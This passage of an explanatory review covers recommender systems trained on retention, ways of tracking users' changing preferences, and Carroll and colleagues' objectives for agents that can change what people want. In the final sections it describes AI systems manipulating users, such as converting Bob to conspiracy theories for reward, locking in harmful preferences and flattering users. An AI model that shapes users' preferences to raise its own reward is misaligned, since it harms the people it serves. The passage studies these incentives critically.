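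Spotify estimates the first factor from responses to recommendations in that part of the app. It estimates the second from people who discovered the podcast more than 60 days earlier anywhere on Spotify, including through search, so it has far more data for this estimate. The system can then credit a recommendation today with the listening predicted over the next two months.

Recommendations of familiar podcasts need more careful scoring, because people return to their favourites without prompting. Maystre and colleagues score a recommendation by multiplying how much it raises the chance of a play today by how much a play today raises later listening. If a listener has an 80% chance of playing her favourite show anyway and an 82% chance if Spotify recommends it, the recommendation gets credit for only the two extra percentage points. They analysed this version on past data but had not tested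 it on users.

They did test the version for new podcasts. In the first experiment, each user received one recommendation in a banner on the home screen. The methods compared did not all choose the same show for 63% of users. Among these users, the group given the long-term method's recommendations was less likely to try the recommended show than the group whose recommendations maximised immediate plays, but spent 81% more minutes on it over 60 days.

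That figure does not account for what people would otherwise have listened to. A second experiment, which gives a better idea of the overall effect, applied the method to a row of podcast recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, users spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts overall. The number of people who made a lasting discovery, meaning a new show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4%.

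Returning to a particular podcast is probably more deliberate than opening an app out of habit, so it is better evidence that the listener values the podcast. Still, the experiments measured listening, and there is no report of people being asked whether they were more satisfied. Counting return days also favours shows that release episodes more often, regardless of how much the listener values them. A daily news podcast can easily reach 40 return days, whereas a weekly series that the listener likes more releases only eight or nine episodes in the same period.

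### PrefRec's comparisons of user histories

Both companies chose by hand what to reward. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, instead learn the reward from comparisons, much as developers of AI assistants do. Where those developers compare two answers, PrefRec compares two stretches of user history, each containing 100 requests. A judge decides which history went better, and the Bradley-Terry model turns these decisions into a reward for every request:

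P(A preferred to B) = exp(total reward in A) / [exp(total reward in A) + exp(total reward in B)]

The judge picks the better history without having to identify which requests made it better. If the judge picks history A, training raises A's total predicted reward relative to B's. One comparison cannot show which of the 100 requests deserve the increase, but over 20,000 pairs, the model learns to predict higher rewards for the kinds of request that appear more often in the better histories. A recommender can then maximise the return from these predicted rewards.

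This method could in principle learn from judgements about lasting benefit, if the judges knew enough about users' lives to make them. In the experiments, however, the judge was a short program. It gave each session a level from 0 to 5 by dividing its length by the user's average session length and rounding down. For visit frequency, it divided the user's average gap between visits by the latest gap. It then chose the history with the higher total. A user whose sessions grew from twenty minutes to two hours would therefore count as a success, whether she had found something she loved or could no longer put her phone down.

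Xue and colleagues tested PrefRec on logs from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform, without a live experiment. It scored 21% higher than the best competing method on session length and 55% higher on visit frequency. The scores used the same levels as the program that judged the training data, so they show that PrefRec learned the program's preferences well, but not that a person would agree with those preferences.

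Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, later kept the return visit as the reward but changed how each item receives credit for it. They treat a return as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of the session, then use a probabilistic model to pass that reward back to every item in the session. They add immediate feedback and retention without discounting, so an item does not lose credit merely for appearing early.

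### Surrogates that arrive sooner

More recent systems often use a surrogate measure instead of waiting for the return visit. Engineers can observe the surrogate early, and it predicts the later outcome they care about. Maystre and colleagues give the example of clinical trials that measure blood pressure because counting heart attacks would take too long.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest, a service for browsing and saving images, systematically searched for surrogates. They began with the rare change from light to sustained use, and measured what people did on a single day relative to their usual behaviour. They then trained a model to predict who would go on to use Pinterest more. Given one user who did and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time. The engineers looked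 for behaviours that were observable during or soon after a session and that still predicted later use after accounting for other behaviours. Saving an image was one of them.

Pinterest then gave each recommendation credit for the useful actions that followed it. If a user opens an image, browses related ones and saves the third, the original recommendation receives a reward for the save, discounted for each step in between. Pinterest trained its existing ranking models to predict these rewards and added the predictions to each item's score. This requires only ordinary prediction, so the company did not have to replace its rankers with reinforcement learning. In a live test, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

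A surrogate can predict an outcome without causing it. The Pinterest team found that saves and close looks at images tended to precede longer sessions, and that people returned sooner after longer sessions. The median difference in return time between sessions above and below five minutes was about 2.2 hours. But someone may save many images, stay for half an hour and come back after lunch because they are planning a new kitchen. Persuading other users to save more images would not necessarily bring them back sooner. The team describes this evidence as observational and relies on live experiments to test each reward.

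In one of those experiments, the team added a penalty for images that people opened but left within a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users. Data from this group suggested that half a second was a better threshold. With separate thresholds, trends in the number of active users were positive for both groups.

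*Save, Revisit, Retain* links an early action to a later one more directly than a general measure of activity does. If a user saves an image and later returns to it, the system credits the recommendation that led to the save. This still does not show whether revisiting the image was useful. Pinterest reports a 0.1% rise in active users.

### Training within a session

Other recent recommenders do use reinforcement learning, but mostly within a single session. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on simulated users. The simulator is an existing recommendation model that predicts whether a person will watch, save or hide a video, or leave. The reward for each recommendation is the predicted probability of a save. With a discount factor of γ = 0.75, the policy's effective horizon is only four videos.

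In a live test on 40 million users, RecoMind increased saves by 3.69% and the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a policy that maximised the immediate chance of a save. The paper presents both as signs of greater "in-session user satisfaction", but the increase in viewing could also mean that people found it harder to stop watching.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to retrieval, the stage at which a recommender first narrows a huge catalogue to a list of candidates. For each music track, the reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track that the user plays, so one like is worth ten complete plays. The system adds up these rewards over an unbroken run of recommended tracks, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

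Their training method, REINFORCE, credits each track with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow it. If a listener likes the next three songs, the current song gets some of the credit, and the policy becomes more likely to choose it in similar situations. Because the logs come from a different recommender, which made different choices, Matveev and colleagues weight each example by how likely the new policy is to make the logged choices compared with the old one. Earlier work calculated this weight from the current choice alone, but their version includes up to ten consecutive choices because the credit for a track also depends on what the recommender plays next. They also cap the weights so that a few unusual sequences cannot dominate.

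On a public dataset of five billion interactions, the estimated return was 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model trained only on tracks that people liked or finished. Both estimates come from past data and rely partly on a model of how listeners would have responded. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates cannot fully replace a live experiment.

Another way to plan a session is to use a language model. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), by Xia, Peng and Wang, describes LERL, a system that combines a language model with a conventional recommender. The language model reads a summary of the content categories a user has seen and how the user responded, then selects the categories to show next. A policy trained with reinforcement learning chooses six items from those categories. When a session ends, the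 language model writes a note on what worked and what did not. Notes from sessions with high total rewards are more likely to appear in later prompts, so the system does part of its credit assignment through text.

Xia and colleagues tested LERL on simulated users, who could stay for at most 20 rounds. The simulator modelled boredom by shortening the session when consecutive lists contained items from the same category. A planner that varies the categories will do well under this rule, but real people do not always want variety. Someone learning to knit may be happy to watch six knitting videos in a row.

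The results also depend on what counts as satisfaction. In one of the two simulated environments, LERL's sessions lasted 16.4 rounds and earned a total reward of 10.5, while sessions with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method, lasted 11.0 rounds and earned 8.8. But the average reward per round was 0.64 with LERL and 0.80 with TD3. LERL's total reward was higher because its users stayed longer, even though they clicked less often in each round.

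### What the papers mean by satisfaction

The systems reward quite different things, although their designers often use similar words for them:

| System | What earns a reward | How far ahead it looks | Live test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLUR | Short gaps between sessions, plus watch time and interactions | Many sessions, with γ = 0.95 for each | Yes |
| Spotify's podcast recommender | Days spent listening to a newly discovered show | 60 days | Yes |
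| PrefRec | Longer sessions or shorter gaps than the user's average | Many requests, with γ = 0.9 for each | No |
| Pinterest's downstream rewards | Saves and other actions that predict later use | Usually the rest of the session | Yes |
| RecoMind | Predicted saves | About four videos | Yes |
| Session-level REINFORCE | Likes and the share of each track played | The rest of a run of recommendations | No |
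| LERL | Clicks by simulated users | Up to 20 rounds | No |

"Long-term" can therefore mean two months or the next few minutes. The newer reinforcement learning systems in the table have shorter horizons than those of Kuaishou and Spotify, which makes credit assignment easier but leaves out whatever happens after the session.

Researchers in this field have long measured satisfaction by length of use. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) used a simulator in which a more satisfied user browsed more items and returned sooner. In that simulator, a recommender cannot increase use without also increasing satisfaction, so the experiment cannot detect a conflict between them.

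A total reward has a similar weakness even when each reward measures the user's experience reasonably well. Unless the total includes a penalty for the user's time, a longer, duller session can score higher than a shorter one.

### Do unhappy users leave?

The main argument for training on retention is that people stop using services they dislike. Cai and colleagues, for example, write that retention reflects user satisfaction. Retention can be measured for every user, including people who would never answer a survey. In a large randomised experiment, a difference in return rates is also good evidence that the recommender affected people's behaviour. And retention can reveal problems that faster measures miss, as it did with Pinterest's penalty for brief looks.

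The argument is most convincing when people can judge a service's quality, have good alternatives, and think about whether to return. It is weaker for an app they open automatically while waiting for a bus.

There is some evidence that unhappy users leave more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared the sentiment in developers' prompts to a software tool with whether they later returned to it. People who did not return had expressed more negative sentiment, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment explained about 2% of the variation in whether people returned. Those who came back were mostly neutral, so their return was not a sign of enthusiasm. Sentiment in prompts is a rough measure of satisfaction, so the true relationship between satisfaction and returning may be stronger.

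People also put up with a lot before they leave a service. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses "tolerance" for cases where a user hesitates over something, engages with it anyway, and ends up frustrated at the wasted effort. A log may record this engagement as interest. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can keep returning to a feed that gives them little, as long as it is slightly better than the alternative. Retention will fall if the service becomes bad enough to abandon, but it may hardly change while the experience goes from good to mediocre.

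Sometimes a service succeeds when its users need it less. If Alice's assistant teaches her to plan her own meals, she may consult it once a month instead of every evening. A reward for short gaps between uses would treat this as a failure. The same problem could arise with a job-search site or a language tutor, whose users eventually want to stop needing help.

Asking people about their intentions could remove some of the ambiguity. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta that asks users whether they intend to return to the platform for content similar to what they have just seen. Unlike a return visit, the answer records a judgement about specific content. But people can intend to return to something they wish they could give up, so the question measures expected retention better than it measures benefit.

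Commercial goals make a rise in retention even harder to interpret. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that its developers first used to increase revenue from a live-streaming feed. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, it later raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper treats these gains as a sign of long-term platform health. They could also be good for users, but the figures would be the same if people were spending more time on the feed without valuing it any more than before.

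As with session length, an operator could use surveys to check what the increase means. It would need to ask a random sample of users from both groups in a retention experiment, some of them weeks later, and include people who had stopped using the app.

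## Representing and tracking preferences that change

Surveys and return visits show, at best, how satisfied someone was. To choose its next action, an agent also has to estimate what that person wants now. Suppose Alice's assistant books her flights. On six work trips she chose the red-eye, an overnight flight that saves her a day but makes her lose a night's sleep. On the next three she chose a morning flight, without prompting from the assistant. The assistant now has to decide which flight to suggest next.

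### Four reasons to stop taking red-eyes

At least four explanations fit these nine bookings:

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it | Best guess for her next work trip alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed context | Her young son came on the last three trips | She still takes red-eyes when she travels alone | Red-eye |
| Satiation | She had taken several red-eyes in a month and was tired of them | She goes back to them after a few weeks' rest | Red-eye, if enough time has passed |
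| Change of values | She decided that sleep matters more than saving a day | She avoids them even when she is alone and rested, and pays extra to do so | Morning flight |
| Error in the earlier guess | She never liked red-eyes, but no other flight fitted her schedule until recently | Whenever a suitable daytime flight existed, she took it | Morning flight |

The assistant would make the same suggestion whether Alice's values had changed or it had misread her earlier choices, but it should treat the old data differently in each case. If her values changed, the six red-eyes correctly showed what she used to want. If the assistant misread them, it should also doubt anything else it inferred from those flights, such as that she doesn't mind losing sleep.

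The assistant cannot distinguish between the four causes using only a list of bookings. It also needs to know who travelled, when, and which flights Alice turned down. It could learn more by offering her a red-eye and a morning flight at similar prices when she is next travelling alone after a quiet month. If she picks the morning flight, context and satiation become less likely. To distinguish between the other two, the assistant would have to check which flights were available on the earlier trips, or ask her.

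*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that uses real people's engagement histories, treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible change in what the user wants. This helps only with random slips. If Alice took three trips with her son, they would count as a pattern even though her taste in flights hadn't changed. *CUPID* (2025) allows for this by giving each user preferences that vary with context, which a model must infer from earlier sessions.

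Real people can also have good reasons for reversing their preferences. In *DRACULA* (2026), 18 people chose again what they wanted an AI research assistant to do. Their new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person had wanted a report to begin with definitions because they suited its audience, but no longer wanted them when imagining reading it alone.

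Large changes in preferences happen, but most experiences don't cause them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, once before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those ratings might have moved anyway, so the experiences may have caused large changes less often than that.

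### Four ways to represent a moving preference

An agent can treat the preference state as hidden and keep a probability for each form it might take. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe how these probabilities should change after each observation. With a finite number of possible states, the rule is

new probability of z ∝ P(o | z) × Σ P(z | z′) × old probability of z′

The sum covers every earlier state z′ and allows for the chance that the user moved from z′ to z. The agent then multiplies this sum by P(o | z), the probability of the latest observation o if z is the true state, and rescales the results so that they add to 1.

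Suppose Alice either likes red-eyes or avoids them, with a 5% chance of switching between trips. She books a morning flight 30% of the time if she likes red-eyes and 90% of the time if she avoids them. If the assistant starts out 5% confident that she avoids them, three morning bookings raise this to 24%, 52% and then 76%. But if it knows her son is coming on all three trips, and that she would then book a morning flight 90% of the time whether or not she likes red-eyes, the bookings are no evidence of her taste. Its confidence rises only to 17%, because she might have changed her mind.

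The weakness of this method is that a designer has to specify the possible states and how each one affects behaviour. If the designer forgets that some routes have no daytime flights, the assistant will attribute every red-eye booking to the user's preferences. An assistant that has kept only its latest probabilities cannot reinterpret those bookings later.

Exponential forgetting needs much less design. The agent mixes its old estimate with the latest choice:

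new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest choice

If a red-eye counts as 1 and a morning flight as 0, three morning flights lower an estimate of 1 to 0.34 with α = 0.3, but only to 0.86 with α = 0.05. A high α makes the estimate respond quickly to real changes, but also shift too far after a family trip. The method doesn't record the reasons for a choice, and it discounts all past evidence at the same rate, so an allergy that Alice mentioned once fades as fast as a passing mood. One of the cruder rules in *TEPA* (2026), a study of outdated memories, is "last-write-wins", under which a single trip with her son would completely replace Alice's preference for red-eyes.

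A third approach separates lasting preferences from temporary ones. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PSPA-BENCH*, use it to generate realistic requests for testing agents that operate smartphone apps. The weight of a long-term preference on day t is

w_long(t) = min{W_max, b + (1 − b) × ln(1 + τ) / ln(1 + C)}

where τ = (t − L) mod C

- L is the day when the user last satisfied the need.
- C is the length of its cycle in days.
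- τ is the number of days since the current cycle began.
- b is the weight at the start of a cycle.
- W_max is the highest weight allowed.

A weekly craving for sushi might have b = 0.2, C = 7 and W_max = 1. Its weight is 0.2 on the day the user eats sushi, 0.73 three days later and 0.95 after six days. The drop after a meal represents satiation. However, the "mod C" term also returns the weight to 0.2 on day seven, even if the user hasn't eaten sushi since.

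The short-term weight rises and falls as a wave:

w_short(t) = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × [sin(2πt/C + φ) + 1] / 2

It moves between w_min and w_max, C is now the length of the short-term cycle, and φ sets where the wave starts. The simulated user then acts on the long-term preference with probability

P_long = w_long / (w_long + w_short)

If w_short is 0.4 on the third day after the sushi, P_long is about 0.65. Human judges preferred the resulting requests to those from a fixed profile in 72.5% of comparisons, and preferred the fixed profile's requests in 24.1%. They judged whether the requests seemed realistic, not whether an agent could recover the weights from someone's behaviour. The formulas change only how strongly a preference counts, so they cannot represent a user who stops liking sushi. They also make short-term wants follow a regular rhythm, regardless of events in the user's life.

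AI assistants mostly keep written notes, which can hold details that a number would lose. In the system of Lu and colleagues, each note has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. Alice's notes might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers red-eyes | Six bookings | Work trips alone | Active |
| Prefers morning flights | Three bookings | Trips with her son | Active |
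| Wants an extra suitcase | One request | The May trip only | Active |
| Likes spicy food | Several orders | Restaurants | Retracted, because she asked the assistant to stop using it |

The status can also show that a later preference has superseded the claim. A retracted claim may still be true, but the assistant should no longer act on it.

Lu and colleagues trained a model to write such notes for each new request. They tested it on 5,000 questions, some of them about changed preferences or requests to forget. An assistant running on the Qwen3.5-397B model answered 53.7% correctly with these notes and 48.9% with the next best memory system. It answered 56.9% correctly when it could read the full history, so the notes had left out something useful. Most of the benefit came from learning which facts mattered to the request: removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered accuracy by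 only 1.3 percentage points, while hiding the current request from the model writing the notes lowered it to about 40%.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

These methods all assume that the user has a preference for the agent to discover. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences are layered, dynamic and constructed through interaction. Alice may at the same time want to sleep, aim to reach a meeting, see herself as a reliable colleague and value time with her family. Some of these layers can change over hours and others over decades. Asking her about a preference can also help form it.

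Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of psychology. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the 1970s that many people chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that describing the same outcomes differently can reverse people's choices. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. In other experiments, people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less.

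If this is right, the assistant influences the user through the questions it asks. Alice might say yes to "Would you like to save a day by flying overnight?" and also to "Would you pay $80 to sleep in your own bed?" Whichever answer the assistant stores could decide her bookings for a year. Kanwal and Tran's model therefore represents how a system frames its options separately from the action it takes, and lets both affect the user's later preferences and beliefs.

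The evidence does not show that people invent all their preferences on the spot, because a person with a stable preference could still give inconsistent answers to leading questions. Kanwal and Tran also note that choosing most often changes preferences that were already weak or uncertain. Their argument therefore applies better to a first choice of travel insurance than to a seat someone has picked for twenty years. An assistant could ask about an unfamiliar choice in two ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the user has not decided.

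### How well assistants keep up

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that tests whether assistants follow preferences from earlier in a long conversation. It has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each. Ten appear in the conversation, and the model has to infer the other three from those ten. A user may state a preference outright, mention it in passing, hint at it through a metaphor or rhetorical question, or reveal it gradually by describing experiences. Unrelated conversation extends the history from about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to as many as 247,000.

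Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model scored their free-form answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. Scores fell as preferences became less explicit and histories grew longer. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which were also the best at following preferences. The other models often failed to bring up preferences in their own answers, so their scores had less room to fall.

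Memory software helped most when users revealed preferences through experiences instead of stating them directly. In those cases, a Qwen3-235B assistant scored 4.29 for awareness with Mem0, a system that extracts and stores facts, and 3.70 with a simple search of past messages. When users stated preferences directly, the assistant scored about 4.5 with both methods. Multiple-choice tests can overstate assistants' abilities, since one model picked the right answer 56% of the time without seeing any history, when guessing would give 25%.

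RealPref mainly tests whether a model recalls and uses a preference, while HorizonBench also tests whether it detects a change. In one HorizonBench example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never states the new preference. Li and colleagues gave 25 models six months of simulated conversation and five possible replies to each question. When a preference had changed, one of the replies usually matched the old preference.

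Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When a preference had changed, an average of 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old one, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The models therefore favoured outdated preferences, but most of their errors had some other cause.

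Newer models still had trouble inferring that a preference had changed. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Showing them only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively, compared with showing those conversations alone. Searching the history made the older models perform worse, because a relevant conversation, such as one about a promotion, may not mention how someone likes to receive advice.

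Assistants should still be careful about inferring a new preference from a life event. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three human judges picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. But they were choosing from five options, and the preference had changed. Outside the benchmark, many people who enjoy Socratic discussion will still enjoy it after becoming chief executives, so it may be better for the assistant to ask whether a preference has changed.

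In the 400 scenarios of *STALE* (2026), models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the newer information. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference valid and changes only the situation. The eight models it covers often kept applying the preference when they should have set it aside, like an assistant that books Alice a red-eye even when she is travelling with her son.

### Which questions are worth asking

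Asking the user can settle many of these doubts, but each question takes effort and may reveal something private. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, each artificial user has 27 preferences, about half of them unknown to the agent at first. Over ten tasks, the researchers measured how well the agent's choices suited the user, minus the costs of asking and disclosure:

| Policy | Questions per user | Net score |
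|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model thinks is most important | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Ask when the answer is worth it over future tasks | About 3.7 | 6.76 |

Asking only when the current task justified it scored 6.66, which was not significantly different from 6.76. Over 20 tasks, counting future uses significantly raised the score by 0.26 for users who had at least one preference worth learning only for repeated use. The method still seems to have asked too much, since it acquired 80.3% of those preferences, while a planner that knew the hidden answers and future tasks acquired only 44.9%.

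The method also does not discount an answer's value for the chance that it will become outdated. In the earlier example, knowing someone's seat preference was worth 0.20 over four bookings, and the penalty for asking was 0.15. If there is a 20% chance of the preference changing between bookings, and an outdated answer is worth nothing, the answer is worth about 0.148 over the four bookings. This is slightly less than the penalty, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

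### When a memory should shape a reply

An assistant can remember a current preference correctly and still give a worse answer by using it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to nine of the person's memories for only one of them.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
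|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers chose questions where memory substantially changed the answer, so the percentages do not show how often memory helps in everyday use, but they do suggest that people dislike having personal details forced into an answer.

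Automatic judges favoured answers with memory more than people did. When people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. On the same comparisons, GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and an existing reward model with access to the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. A developer who used either judge as the reward could train an assistant to personalise more than its users want.

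The researchers then trained a reward model on people's own choices. It compares the two answers on 12 features, including the relevance of the memories, unjustified assumptions about the person, length and number of headings. It multiplies each difference by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the person prefers the answer with memory. The model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not trained on, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. Headings and length had the largest weights, so the model had partly learned what people like in any answer.

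People's inconsistency limits how accurate a model of their preferences can be. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 74% of the time if their original preference had been strong and 59% of the time if it had been slight.

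## Choosing which version of a person the agent should satisfy

Suppose an assistant could track Alice's preferences perfectly. It would know that in the spring she wanted help eating well, that tonight she wants a burger, and how she will feel about the burger next year. It would still have to decide which version of Alice to satisfy, and its own actions could change what she later wants. If it talked her out of worrying about her health, she would become easier to please, and she might be sincerely content with a change that would have horrified her in the spring.

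Carroll and colleagues developed a formal model of this problem and used it to compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

### A reward function for each preference state

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a whole family of them. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
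- Θ is the set of preference states the person could be in. A single one is written θ.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a turns state s and preference state θ into s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step as the person would rate it in preference state θ.

A person in one preference state can also rate what happens while they are in another. For example, a sober person may have firm views on whether a friend should hand them the car keys later that night, when they are drunk.

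A designer can add θ to the state of an ordinary decision process and write a single reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′), but must still decide what reward to enter when hungry Alice gets her burger. The mathematics allows either hungry Alice's rating or the rating she would have given in the spring. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP can be converted into an ordinary decision process whose state includes the full history, but the designer must first choose a rule for scoring whole histories.

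The choice does not matter if a single policy is best by the ratings of every preference state the person could reach under at least one policy. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous".

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. He rates each step as follows:

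| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before influence | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after influence | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by Bob's preferences before the influence is the worst by his preferences afterwards, and vice versa. Before the influence, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Afterwards, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 to the sceptical Bob and −300 to the converted one, while showing conspiracy theories every time is worth −300 and 300 respectively.

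### Letting the present or later self judge

Real-time reward adds up the ratings that the person gives at each step, in whatever preference state they are in by then:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

This objective is appealing because it lets the person experiencing each moment judge it. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning come close to it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. For Bob, though, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of doing nothing score 30, so the best policy under this objective is to convert him.

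The sum also treats a point from one preference state as equal to a point from another. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the sum therefore favours influencing a person, even though both the original and the influenced versions of that person prefer the agent to do nothing. In the original state, the person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, the ratings are 25 and 20. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced person rates both actions higher.

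Final reward uses the preference state at the end to rate every step. This is attractive because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. The usual form of RLHF is similar, since a rater reads a whole answer before judging it, and each word has already had a chance to affect the judgement. This objective gives an agent even more reason to influence Bob. Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory loses the agent 100 points, but under final reward it gains 100, because Bob approves of it by the time he judges. A single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Chat assistants may flatter users for a similar reason.

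### Holding on to the original self

The initial reward objective scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start, so the agent cannot gain by changing those preferences. A developer would approximate this objective by fitting a reward model to someone's current preferences and then training an assistant on that model over long simulated conversations.

This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep supplying conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that its user would otherwise have come to question.

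Refitting the reward every few months may not help, because by then Bob would sincerely ask for more of the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives another reason to doubt retraining. AI systems can change what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, while people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. This objection is stronger against one more round of retraining than against retraining that continues as people's vocabulary catches up.

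Lock-in can also involve trivial preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but enjoys any task more after doing it. Putting a single onion in a pot raises her enjoyment of handling onions from 0 to 0.5. An agent maximising her initial reward would physically block her from the onion. An agent maximising real-time reward might instead block the plates until she gave up and turned to onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy.

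Serving someone's initial preferences can also cause them to lose those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every step of it at −10.

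Suppose the ambitious Derek would rate each of those steps at 10. Ten steps as a poet then score 100 under initial reward, while Derek's own ratings at the time total −100. The assistant keeps urging him on because the sum leaves out his present ratings, and it would do the same however low they were. Many people accept unhappiness for the sake of work they value, but Derek no longer wants the life that is making him unhappy.

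### Limiting the agent's influence

Natural-shift reward rates each step using the preferences the person might have had at that time without the agent, weighted by their probabilities. The preferences used for rating can therefore change over time, but the agent can't influence how they change. If Alice would have had a 70% chance of still caring about her diet next spring without the agent, her health-conscious ratings would count for 70% of the reward then. Some research on recommenders has used a similar objective.

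This objective also fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant he would never have become a poet, so he would have remained ambitious. The objective therefore still uses the ambitious Derek's ratings, and the assistant makes him a poet. The objective also cannot help people develop better than they would have on their own. If someone would have become addicted without the agent, it uses the ratings of their addicted self.

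Constrained real-time reward adds up people's ratings as they go, but allows only policies that leave the probabilities of their future preference states the same as they would be without the agent. Carroll and colleagues propose this objective and do not match it to any existing training practice. It rules out influence by definition, so it protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also stop a tutor from changing what a student believes or enjoys. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

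Myopic reward counts only the person's rating of the next step. Most recommenders in use are trained roughly this way, and so are chat assistants under standard RLHF if each reply counts as one step. An agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to accept a lower rating now in order to change someone. It would leave a sceptical Bob alone, because showing him the first conspiracy theory would reduce its reward by 100. But it would show conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believed them, and it can still choose influence that raises its reward immediately, such as clickbait.

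### Choosing an authority or requiring agreement

Privileged reward treats one preference state as the right one and uses its ratings throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues did this by treating the judgement of system 2 as what a person really wants. Methods that try to correct people's choices for cognitive biases have a similar aim. So does Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

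The agent may behave well if the designer picks the right state, but the designer cannot tell which state that is from the ratings alone. Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the energised Diana and the sceptical Bob. No formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action can give both answers.

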